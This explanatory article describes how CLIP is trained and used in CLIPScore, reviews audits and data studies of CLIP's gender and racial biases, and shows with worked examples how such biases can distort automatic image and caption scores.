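# How biases in CLIP distort automatic scores for images and captions

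## What is CLIP, and how is it used to score images and captions?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. OpenAI released it in 2021, and the name usually also covers open reproductions that other groups have since trained on public data. CLIP belongs to a wider family of CLIP-style models, which have one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, called an embedding.

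OpenAI presented CLIP mainly as a way to recognise what is in a picture, but researchers soon found its score for how well a picture and a caption match useful too. They use it to grade machine-generated captions and pictures, to build models of what people find attractive, and to decide which web data a new model trains on. These uses all depend on a higher score meaning a better match. But CLIP learned what counts as a match from the web, so its scores can be wrong where they reflect web authors' habits in describing women and men, familiar and unfamiliar places, or common and unusual scenes.

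### Training by matching pairs

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes collecting 400 million image-text pairs from public web sources. The researchers searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, to cover many subjects, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so the collection leaned towards English.

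CLIP's developers first trained a model to predict the caption of each image word by word. It learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words occurred, ignoring their order. They then switched to the easier task of predicting which whole text belongs to which image, which was four times as efficient as the baseline. This is called contrastive training, and one step of it works as follows.

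1. Draw a batch of N image-text pairs. OpenAI used N = 32,768.
2. Pass each image through the image encoder and each text through the text encoder, and scale every embedding to length one.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This gives an N by N table, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N mismatches everywhere else.
4. Compute a loss that is low when the diagonal entries are high and the others low.
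5. Adjust the weights of both encoders slightly so that the loss falls, and draw the next batch.

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Three invented pairs are enough to show the loss at work. The first photo shows a dog on a beach and the second a red bus. The third shows a bowl of soup, with a dog waiting beside the table. Suppose that partway through training the similarities are these:

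| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Bus photo | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Soup photo | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The procedure divides each entry by a temperature, which the model learns during training and which OpenAI started at 0.07. The dog photo's row becomes 4, 2, 1. A softmax then turns the row into probabilities. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the correct text gets 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84, and the row's loss is −ln 0.84 = 0.17. In the bus row, the correct text gets 0.91, for a loss of 0.09. In the soup row, it ties with the dog text at 0.47, for a loss of 0.76. The same calculation down the columns, which matches each text to an image, gives losses of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.24. The average of all six losses is 0.30, compared with ln 3 = 1.10 for a table of equal entries.

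Most of the remaining loss comes from the soup row, so training will push the soup photo towards "a bowl of soup" and away from "a dog on a beach", even though the photo contains a dog. The loss depends only on which text appeared with which picture on the web, not on whether the text is true of the picture. Any pattern that helps the model tell pairs apart will lower the loss, whether or not it relates to accuracy.

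*RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) traces two weaknesses of CLIP-based evaluation to this design. The texts compete for each image, even when several describe it correctly, and the encoder condenses the whole image into one vector, which loses fine detail.

The trained model can label pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one text per candidate label, such as "A photo of a cat.", and picks the text whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This matched an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Using the template "A photo of a …" instead of the bare label raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The model performed poorly on satellite images, tumour detection and counting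 objects in synthetic scenes. Researchers later applied the same procedure to FairFace, a set of labelled face photographs, to audit social bias.

### From a similarity to a score

Before CLIP, the usual way to grade a machine-written caption was to compare it with captions that people had written for the same image. Two common metrics of this kind are CIDEr, which counts shared word sequences and gives rare ones more weight, and SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that the captions mention. Such references cost money to collect, and a good caption that uses different words scores badly. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed to drop the references and ask CLIP directly. For an image embedding v and a caption embedding c, their score is

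CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

CLIPScore puts "A photo depicts" before each caption because this slightly improved agreement with people's judgments. To grade a captioning system, it averages the scores over all images. It sets negative cosines to zero, although none appeared in practice, where the cosines ranged from about 0 to about 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1 without changing any ranking.

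A caption with a cosine similarity of 0.31 to its image thus scores 2.5 × 0.31 = 0.775. This is close to the average of 0.782 that Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) found for human captions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*.

CLIPScore is a reference-free metric because it compares the caption only with the image. When reference captions exist, RefCLIPScore also takes them into account. It is the harmonic mean of the CLIPScore and the cosine between the candidate and its closest reference, again with negatives set to zero. In the example, the CLIPScore is 0.775. If the closest reference has a cosine of 0.87 to the candidate, the RefCLIPScore is 2 × 0.775 × 0.87 / (0.775 + 0.87) = 0.82.

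The useful part of the scale is narrow. In the comparison by Sarto and colleagues, captions from Show and Tell, a 2015 model, averaged 0.715, human captions averaged 0.782, and long descriptions from Llama 3.2 averaged 0.832. A systematic shift of a few hundredths is therefore large compared with the differences people use the score to measure.

Papers also differ in the constant and the encoder. Lu and colleagues multiply the cosine by 100, while others report the raw cosine, so the same match can appear as 0.31, 0.775 or 31. Hessel and colleagues cautioned that their constant fits only the CLIP version they used, ViT-B/32, because cosines from larger versions may be spread differently.

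### How well it agreed with people

The 2021 validation compared the new score with older metrics on several sets of human judgements. In the table, Kendall's τ (times 100) measures how closely two rankings agree, where 0 means no relation and 100 means perfect agreement. Pairwise accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the metric scores the correct item higher, so guessing yields 50.

| Test | Measure | CLIPScore | RefCLIPScore | CIDEr | SPICE |
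|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert: expert ratings from 1 to 4 | τ | 51.2 | 53.0 | 43.9 | 44.9 |
| Flickr8K-CF: crowd workers' yes/no votes | τ | 34.4 | 36.4 | 24.6 | 24.4 |
| Composite: human ratings | τ | 53.8 | 55.4 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| Pascal-50S: the better of two captions | accuracy, % | 80.7 | 83.1 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| FOIL: one noun swapped, one reference | accuracy, % | 87.2 | 91.0 | 82.5 | 75.5 |
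| FOIL: the same, four references | accuracy, % | 87.2 | 92.6 | 90.6 | 86.1 |

CLIPScore was a clear advance for scoring literal descriptions of everyday photographs, and it needed no reference captions. The researchers also checked that CLIP was not merely remembering its training data. They generated two captions for each of 250 personal photographs that had never been online. CLIPScore picked the caption most of the researchers preferred in 86% of cases, close to the 93% rate at which the researchers agreed with each other.

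This advantage had limits. When both captions in a Pascal-50S pair were written by humans and correct, accuracy fell to 56.5%, so CLIPScore is much better at telling correct captions from incorrect ones than at ranking two correct ones. CIDEr, when given four reference captions, did better than CLIPScore at detecting swapped nouns. On news photographs, whose captions name people and occasions that can't be confirmed from the image alone, CLIPScore matched human choices 65% of the time, against 93% for METEOR, an older metric that uses reference captions. Hessel and colleagues advised against reference-free scoring for news captions. When people compared a plain description with a livelier comment on the same picture, they found the livelier one more engaging in 65% of cases, but CLIPScore ranked the plain one higher in 80%.

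They also warned about social bias, writing that "model-based metrics like CLIP-S reflect the biases of the pre-training data". As evidence, they cited an OpenAI audit in which CLIP disproportionately assigned images of men to classes related to crime. The agreement figures in the table don't measure this bias. They are averages over whole collections, and a metric can do well on average while consistently erring on one group of images.

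### Four uses

Grading captions was the CLIP score's original use and is still a common one. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, call reference-free evaluators "now standard" for this task, although the survey by Sarto and colleagues lists newer metrics that agree better with human judgments (up to 58.4 on Flickr8K-Expert, against 51.2 for the CLIP score). The score is also used beyond everyday photographs. *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026) applies it to descriptions of damaged buildings in satellite images, a type of picture that CLIP itself was weak at labelling in 2021.

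When the same procedure is used to grade generated images, the text is the prompt and the score goes to the image instead of the caption. Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *EMoE*, call the score widely used for this "despite its known biases", so they also report two other metrics. *EPIG* (2026), on images that express an emotion, and *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), on making a generator forget a concept, also rely on the score.

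Other scoring models are also built on CLIP. An aesthetic predictor uses CLIP's image embedding to score visual appeal, without any text. *InternVL-U* (2026), a report on a model that reads and edits images, uses one alongside CLIPScore. Preference models, which predict which of several generated images people will choose, often start from CLIP's weights.

Finally, builders of training data use the similarity to decide which image-text pairs from the web to keep. LAION, a family of public image-text datasets, was filtered this way, and open CLIP models and image generators were then trained on the remaining pairs. Curators also use the similarity to check data. *S1-MMAlign* (2026), a dataset of scientific figures, cites an 18% rise in the mean CLIP score as evidence that its rewritten captions fit the figures better.

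CLIPScore's wide use does not show that it suits a given task. In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) prompted four image generators for scenes of simple solids that obey a stated rule, such as every cube having a sphere behind it, and had annotators record what each image showed. They then computed how often a correct image outscores an incorrect one, with 0.5 being chance. CLIPScore's results ranged from 0.46 to 0.57, and correct and incorrect images had the same average cosine similarity, 0.22. These were synthetic scenes with long prompts, scored with a variant of CLIP made for long text, so the result does not carry over to ordinary captions. Metrics that put questions to a large vision-language model were also close to chance on images from the two strongest generators, though they did well on images from the weaker ones.

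### Encoder bias, metric bias and random error

A wrong score can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

An encoder bias is a skew in the embeddings, present before any caption is scored. For example, the audit that Hessel and colleagues cited found that embeddings of photographs of men were too close to those of words about crime. Such a skew does not necessarily affect every score. If none of the captions being compared mentions crime, the skew may not affect their ranking.

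Metric bias is a systematic difference in scores between groups or domains that isn't explained by differences in quality or correctness. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested for gender bias by giving each photograph two captions that differed only in the words "man" and "woman". They computed the pairwise accuracy, which is how often the correct caption scored higher, separately for pictures of women and of men with the same profession, activity or object. They considered the metric biased for that concept if the two accuracies differed significantly (p < 0.05, with bootstrap resampling). For one photograph, the caption with the wrong gender scored 0.75 and the correct one 0.72. A single reversal like this could be due to chance, but it is evidence of metric bias if such reversals happen more often for one gender than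 for the other.

Random scoring error does not consistently push scores up or down. An image generator starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that CLIPScore ranked generators differently from seed to seed, even with 1,000 prompts. The score for a single image and caption can also be unstable. In *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) hid random parts of the image and the caption and recomputed the score many times. The scores stayed close together for some pairs and spread widely for others, a difference that is lost when only one score is published for each pair.

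Averaging over more images reduces random error but not bias. If individual scores vary around their true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 1,000 independent images has a standard deviation of only 0.05 / √1000, or about 0.0016. An error that small can still change the ranking of two generators with very similar scores. But if the metric also scores one group 0.03 too low, that group's average will be 0.03 too low however many images are included, and a larger sample will only make the wrong average look more certain.

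## What social biases does CLIP have, and how far does its training data explain them?

OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP for social bias the year they released it and found that its embeddings link some groups of people with insulting or stereotyped words. Later researchers tested many more models and searched the training data for the source of these links. They can now predict much of the gender bias from the data but have had less success with racial bias.

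### The 2021 audits

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) used zero-shot classification with CLIP to label 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of cropped portraits of people in seven race categories. Of the 21 candidate labels, fourteen named a race and a gender. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". None of these seven can be right for a cropped portrait, so each use of one counts as an error.

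CLIP gave 4.9% of the portraits a non-human label. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. The rates by race were as follows.

| Race category | Crime-related label, % of portraits | Non-human label, % of portraits |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
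| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Black people received non-human labels almost twice as often as the next group. This is the audit's most disturbing result, and it matches an old racist insult. White people, however, received crime-related labels most often, closely followed by Indian people, and Black people came fourth.

The way zero-shot classification works may explain part of this. CLIP picks a harmful label only if that label is more similar to the portrait than all 14 descriptions of race and gender, so the error rate also depends on how well those descriptions fit. If web authors seldom mention that someone is White, the description "White" may be a weak match even for White faces, which would make CLIP more likely to pick a crime-related label. *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did find that CLIP was comparatively poor at recognising White faces in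 FairFace. But Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it remains a guess.

How often CLIP assigns harmful labels depends on the list of labels as well as the model. People under 20 had received harmful labels more often than older people, so Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" and repeated the test with the same model and photographs. The share of people aged 10 to 19 with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share among people in their thirties barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Many of the young people had received a harmful label only because no label on the original list suited them better.

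The researchers also labelled photographs of members of the US Congress, this time keeping every label above a chosen probability, not just the top one. With 300 occupations to choose from and a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both women and men included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With a second list, drawn from commercial image-recognition services, CLIP attached words about hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. Reading only the top label would miss the weaker associations, but they can still affect CLIPScore, which has no threshold and returns a similarity for any caption it receives.

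*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) reviews an early study of image search, which removed the gendered words from COCO captions and used CLIP to find matching pictures. On average, 6.4 of the top ten results showed men. Ali and colleagues point out that this number is hard to interpret without the share of men in the whole collection. Averaging can also hide bias, because if "home-maker" returns mostly women and "technician" mostly men, the average looks neutral. The paper also describes a test on 10,000 synthetic portraits, in which CLIP tended to label the same faces female and attractive, and the same faces male and rich.

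### How an association test works

An association test averages similarities instead of choosing the label with the highest one. Psychologists developed such tests for people, and computer scientists adapted them to embeddings. The test compares how two groups, such as photographs of women (X) and of men (Y), relate to two sets of words, such as pleasant words (A) and unpleasant words (B). It has three steps.

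1. For each photograph w, take its mean cosine similarity to the pleasant words and subtract its mean similarity to the unpleasant words. Call the result s(w).
2. Average s over each group and subtract one average from the other.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of s over all the photographs. The result is the effect size, d.

In symbols, s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B, and

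d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

Here is an invented example with four photographs.

| Photograph | Mean similarity to pleasant words | Mean similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Woman 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Man 1 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Man 2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The women average 0.03 and the men 0.00. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.0208, so d = 0.03 / 0.0208 = 1.44. This is a large effect, because d can only range from −2 to 2 when the groups are the same size.

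Dividing by the standard deviation lets us compare models whose similarities are spread differently, but it hides the size of the gap in the units that a score uses. In the example, a d of 1.44 comes from a gap of 0.03 in cosine similarity. If every value of s were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.44. A large d shows that a model separates two groups consistently, but the gap between them may still be small.

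### Gender, race, age and nationality

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of association tests so far, with 26 tests on each of 131 CLIP-style models. Each test measured which of two groups a model associated more strongly with pleasant things. Some tests compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, to check that the method finds undisputed associations. The others compared women with men, European Americans with African Americans, and young people with old people. The tests used pictures or text for the groups, and pictures or text for the pleasant and unpleasant things, in all four combinations. People had rated the pleasantness of the words and pictures beforehand.

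In 79% of the results, the association had the same direction that earlier research had found in people. The flower and instrument tests gave the largest effects, with d above 1. Effects for social groups were smaller and varied more from model to model.

Women were on average closer to pleasant things than men were in all four combinations. European Americans were closer than African Americans in three of the four. The exception was photographs of people compared with words, where African Americans were closer on average. That combination is the most like scoring a caption, so CLIP-based scores do not necessarily favour White people. For age, older people were closer to pleasant things when the test used photographs of people, but younger people were closer when it used names and words. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the older names in their text tests are rare, so the models may represent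 them poorly.

None of these tests covers nationality, for which there is less evidence. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, by Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, introduces So-B-IT, a list of 374 words covering ten types of bias, and uses it to test CLIP. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) reports that this work showed CLIP disproportionately associates toxic descriptions with Muslim, Black and immigrant identities. The 2025 paper also audits four multilingual CLIP-style models in ten languages, and its results contradict the common intuition that training on more languages reduces bias.

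Unlike the other studies, Sun and colleagues offered models neutral labels such as "person" alongside insults and compliments. If a model correctly labels men as "man" but often labels women as "person", it treats the two groups differently even though neither label is offensive. They found bias in all four models they tested, including CLIP. For example, ALIGN was much more likely to label men than women as "genius". Their charts rescale each model's probabilities separately, so they show which groups a model treats differently but not which model is most biased.

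Newer encoders show less bias on some measures. SigLIP is a CLIP-style model from Google that learns to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor and measures how often each model links a random object, such as a car, with men rather than women. An unbiased model would link it with men half the time. SigLIP did so in more than 85% of cases, 35.5 percentage points away from an even split, while SigLIP 2 at the same size was 7.3 points away.

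This is a large improvement, but its cause is uncertain. Tschannen and colleagues filtered the training data to balance women and men and to weaken links between gender and occupation, but they also changed the training method and the mix of languages. In their other fairness tests, they measured accuracy by income and region and found little or no gain. They do not report whether the links between gender and occupation became weaker.

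*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether gender interferes with a judgement that has a correct answer. It had 194 public models decide whether celebrities in photographs had blonde hair. Blond men are rare in the collection, and a model that has learned to connect blonde hair with women will tend to misclassify them. The paper divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, and reported each model's accuracy on its worst group, usually the blond men.

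Models with the original CLIP design averaged 71.0% on this measure, compared with 87.0% for SigLIP models and 86.4% for SigLIP 2 models. The CLIP models varied widely (standard deviation 16.5 points), so some did as well as the newer models. SigLIP 2 did no better than SigLIP here despite its much lower tendency to link objects with men, so progress on one measure of gender bias does not guarantee progress on another.

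### What the training data contain

Researchers long blamed such biases on the training data but could not check. OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, and the public LAION datasets are too large to label by hand. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) solved this by labelling the people in LAION-400M automatically. They used the 376 million image-text pairs still online when they downloaded the dataset in 2022, about 91% of the original.

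To build the labels, the researchers first used an object detector to draw 277 million boxes around people. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably agree with human ones on such small pictures. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

To label gender, they used three large vision-language models to sort a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, and used them to train a smaller classifier to label the whole dataset. For race and ethnicity they did much the same with seven categories, starting from images whose captions contained related words such as the names of countries. The labels record how a person looks to a viewer, which may differ from how the person identifies.

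The checks on this process gave mixed results:

- One person reviewed the detector's boxes on 200 images. On 82.5% of the images they were correct, on 10% a box surrounded something that was not a person, and on 7.5% a person had no box.
- The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on test images from the same source, and 95% and 90% accurate on two other datasets with human labels.
- The race classifier was 87.4% accurate on its own test images. When two people labelled 648 images independently, their agreement with the classifier was 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was only 0.654.

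The classifier thus agreed with people on race about as well as people agreed with one another, but they agreed only modestly. The gender labels are more reliable, because the classifier never confused women with men in the human check. It erred by assigning a gender, sometimes based on clothing, where people found gender unclear.

Men appear in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. White people appear in about 28%, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes show no clear sign of race or ethnicity.

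Girrbach and colleagues then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" or "arrest". They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
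| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People who look Middle Eastern are thus about three times as common next to crime words as in the dataset overall. The captions are also more negative for some groups. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for men and 21% of those for women were negative. Middle Eastern people had the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group, at 40%. A separate analysis of topics linked Middle Eastern men with weapons and the military, while the topics for White people included everyday matters such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers.

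The list of crime words includes "arrest", "suspect" and "prosecution", so a photograph with one of these words in its caption may show a police officer, a lawyer or a victim rather than a criminal. CLIP trains on the pairing of face and word regardless of the person's role.

These figures fit some of the 2021 results and contradict others. Men are linked with crime in both. But White people appear with crime words less often than expected in LAION-400M, while OpenAI's CLIP gave crime-related labels to portraits of White people more often than to portraits of any other group. OpenAI trained CLIP on different data, and competition between labels may also have contributed. Counting words and faces in LAION-400M is therefore not enough to explain that audit's results.

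### How well the data predict the bias

Girrbach and colleagues also used the annotations to compare bias in the data with bias in a model for 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the captions containing it whose images showed only women or only men, and computed the share showing women. They then ran an association test for the same word on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They subtracted the word's mean similarity to photographs of men from its mean similarity to photographs of women, and divided the difference by the standard deviation.

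The two measures rose and fell together. A straight line fitted through the 2,261 points accounted for 71% of the variation between words (an R² of 0.71) when the test photographs came from LAION-400M itself, and for 57% and 64% with two other sets of photographs. The researchers found similar trends in 12 CLIP models. They also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures for each word and counted the women. For these pictures, R² was 0.63 and 0.64. In summary, they say that the data predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias.

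The 60 to 70% describes variation across words, not how much of the bias in any one word comes from the data. Suppose 90% of the pictures captioned "nurse" show women, and 10% of those captioned "plumber" do. The line predicts that CLIP will place "nurse" closer to women and "plumber" closer to men. An R² of 0.64 means that such predictions account for 64% of the variance in bias between words. The remaining 36% could come from subtler patterns in the data, the training process or errors in the labels.

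R² doesn't measure whether the model exaggerates the bias in its data either, so it can be close to 1 even when the model makes that bias much worse. If CLIP doubled every imbalance in the data, the fitted line would be steeper, but R² would stay the same. R² would also stay the same if CLIP moved every word towards men by the same amount, because that would only shift the line.

The fit also doesn't prove that the imbalance in the data causes CLIP's bias. The data came before the model, so the model can't have caused the imbalance, but many other things vary with a word's share of women. Captions about nurses, for example, also mention hospitals and uniforms, which have gender associations of their own that could pass to "nurse" indirectly. The gender labels could also inflate the fit, because the classifier that produced them is itself a modified SigLIP model and sometimes relies on clothing.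 If CLIP relies on the same cues, the two will share some errors. This may be one reason the fit was best on photographs from LAION-400M, which the researchers had also used to train the classifier.

A direct test would be to change the balance of women and men for some words, retrain the model and see whether the bias for those words changed. Girrbach and colleagues did not do this. SigLIP 2's developers came closest. They balanced the data and obtained a much less biased model, but they also made other changes. Together with Girrbach and colleagues' findings, this result is strong evidence that imbalance in the data is a main source of gender bias.

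The same analysis was inconclusive for race because the words appeared too rarely with people who were not White. The claim that data explain most of CLIP's bias therefore rests on evidence about gender, particularly for words that name kinds of people. The fit for gender was worse on the So-B-IT list, which has many general adjectives.

### Data, size and architecture across 131 models

Another way to study the role of data is to compare models trained on different datasets. Ghate and colleagues compared 131 models, which covered 26 datasets, 55 architectures and sizes from 102 million to 5 billion parameters. They used a regression to estimate how the effect size d changes with the dataset, architecture, number of parameters and amount of data, holding the other three constant each time.

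The choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect, but architecture, model size and dataset size did not. The researchers grouped the datasets into families and compared each family with CC12M, a small collection whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". The increase in d was 0.31 for MetaCLIP, 0.33 for LAION, 0.35 for OpenAI's data and 0.61 for DFN, whose makers used a neural network to select the best image-text pairs.

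This analysis has two limitations as evidence about social bias. First, the regression pools all 26 tests, including those on flowers and weapons. A model that more strongly associates flowers, rather than insects, with pleasantness gets a higher d, and few people would call that a harmful bias. The high figure for DFN may partly reflect this. Second, CC12M is much smaller than most of the other datasets, so its size could explain some of the apparent effect of its careful editing. The large web collections other than DFN differ little from each other, with increases between 0.31 and 0.40.

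The first point also affects how to read the study's other main result, that models with more bias tend to perform better. Ghate and colleagues compared d with performance on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. The correlation was strong for instruments and weapons (0.71 to 0.82) and moderate to strong for flowers and insects (0.44 to 0.69). Most correlations for race and age were not significant, and the only significant one for race (0.35) came when both the people and the pleasant things were pictures. For gender, the correlation was negative in two of the four combinations (−0.51 and −0.27), so better models tended to place women less far ahead of men in pleasantness. The results show that better models have clearer associations about things, but not that they are generally more prejudiced about people.

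*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) is a smaller but more tightly controlled study. It compares OpenAI's CLIP with open models that have the same encoder size, training objective and number of training pairs (400 million) but were trained on LAION data. Its main measure is the skew, the relative difference between two groups in how often a model gives them a harmful label. If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminal, the skew is (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.08 = 0.50. For race, the paper averages the skew over all pairs of groups.

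With the large encoder, the skew between women and men in crime-related labels on FairFace was 0.23 for OpenAI's data and 2.18 for LAION. The skew between races was larger for OpenAI's data, at 5.28 against 2.76. With the small encoder, OpenAI's data had the larger gender skew, at 1.19 against 0.45. The source of the data clearly affects bias, but neither source is fairer in general, and any overall ranking of datasets would depend on the group, harm and encoder chosen.

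### Do larger datasets make the bias worse?

LAION-2B is about five times as large as LAION-400M, and independent groups have trained or tested models on both. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in LAION-2B. It also found that filtering out unsafe images does not remove all the harmful text, because an acceptable picture can have a hateful caption.

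Al Sahili and colleagues tested what this does to the models. Their table compares the two datasets in 24 cases, covering two sets of photographs, two encoder sizes, gender and race, and three kinds of label. The skew rose in 14 cases and fell in 10, which does not support their conclusion that more LAION data makes every measure of bias worse. PATA, the second set of photographs, shows people in settings such as offices. The results for crime-related labels follow.

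| Photographs and encoder | Gender skew, 400M → 2B | Race skew, 400M → 2B |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, small encoder | 0.45 → 1.07 | 1.64 → 1.30 |
| FairFace, large encoder | 2.18 → 2.65 | 2.76 → 4.02 |
| PATA, small encoder | 1.86 → 1.98 | 0.69 → 1.34 |
| PATA, large encoder | 3.10 → 1.24 | 2.18 → 4.64 |

The most consistent result is that the race skew rose sharply in the large encoder on both sets of photographs. The exact numbers are uncertain, though, because the large LAION models gave crime-related labels to only about 3% of the 10,954 FairFace portraits, or about 47 per race category on average. With counts this low, a few portraits can change a ratio considerably.

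*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) describes a test that keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the training dataset, from LAION-400M to LAION-2B. The test images are standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Database. Girrbach and colleagues summarise later results from this research. In some large models, the larger dataset raised the rate of "criminal" labels by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, while in some small models it lowered the rate. Two research groups using different photographs have therefore found that more LAION data strengthened the link between race and crime in large encoders. Large encoders may have more capacity to learn such associations, but neither group tested this.

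Sarridis and colleagues got a more favourable result with their hair-colour test. Across their 194 models, those trained on more data tended to be more accurate on the worst group, with a rank correlation of 0.57. When models differed only in size, the larger one did worse in 16 of 26 comparisons, although size correlated with higher accuracy across all the models (0.48). Data quality also mattered. Models trained on DFN-5B, a carefully selected dataset, averaged 86.2% on the worst group, compared with 76.0% for LAION-2B. The DFN family of datasets had the strongest associations in the study by Ghate and colleagues.

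The two kinds of result are compatible because they measure different things. Blond men have a correct label, and a model that has seen more of them will recognise them more often. For models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection available in several sizes, accuracy on the worst group rose from 44.4% with 13 million pairs to 82.1% with 12.8 billion. Their accuracy on ImageNet also rose, from 3.8% to 74.7%, so much of the gain on blond men was probably part of a general improvement. An association between a face and the word "criminal" has no correct answer for the model to learn, and more training will not remove it if the additional web data repeats it.

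## How does a bias in CLIP become an error in a score?

The same bias in CLIP's embeddings can reverse the result of one comparison between systems but not affect another, because its effect depends on the content of each system's images or captions.

### A score with an offset

We can treat each score as a sum of three parts:

score = true match + offset for the group or domain + noise.

The true match is the score a pair would get if only the fit between text and image counted. The offset is a fixed amount that CLIP adds or subtracts for every item of one kind, such as every photograph of an older person. It is metric bias written as a number. The noise is random error, which averages out over many items and leaves

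measured gap between A and B = true gap + (group's share in A − group's share in B) × offset.

The offset cancels when two generators show the affected group equally often. If each shows older people in 30% of its pictures, both scores drop by the same amount, so the bias doesn't change their ranking, however large it is.

Suppose CLIP scores images of one group 0.02 too low, and this group appears in 50% of generator A's images but only 10% of generator B's. The bias then lowers A's average score by 0.01 and B's by 0.002.

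| | True average | Effect of the offset | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.305 | 0.50 × −0.02 = −0.010 | 0.295 |
| Generator B | 0.300 | 0.10 × −0.02 = −0.002 | 0.298 |

Generator A is better by 0.005, but the offset lowers its score by 0.008 relative to B's, so B appears to lead by 0.003. Comparing the generators separately on images of the group and on all other images would reveal A's lead.

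Researchers report gaps this small. In *Generate Any Scene*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own best pictures and count a rise in CLIPScore from 0.3167 to 0.3206 as an improvement. Other metrics rose too, so the improvement may well be real, but an offset like the one in the example could produce or hide a change of 0.004.

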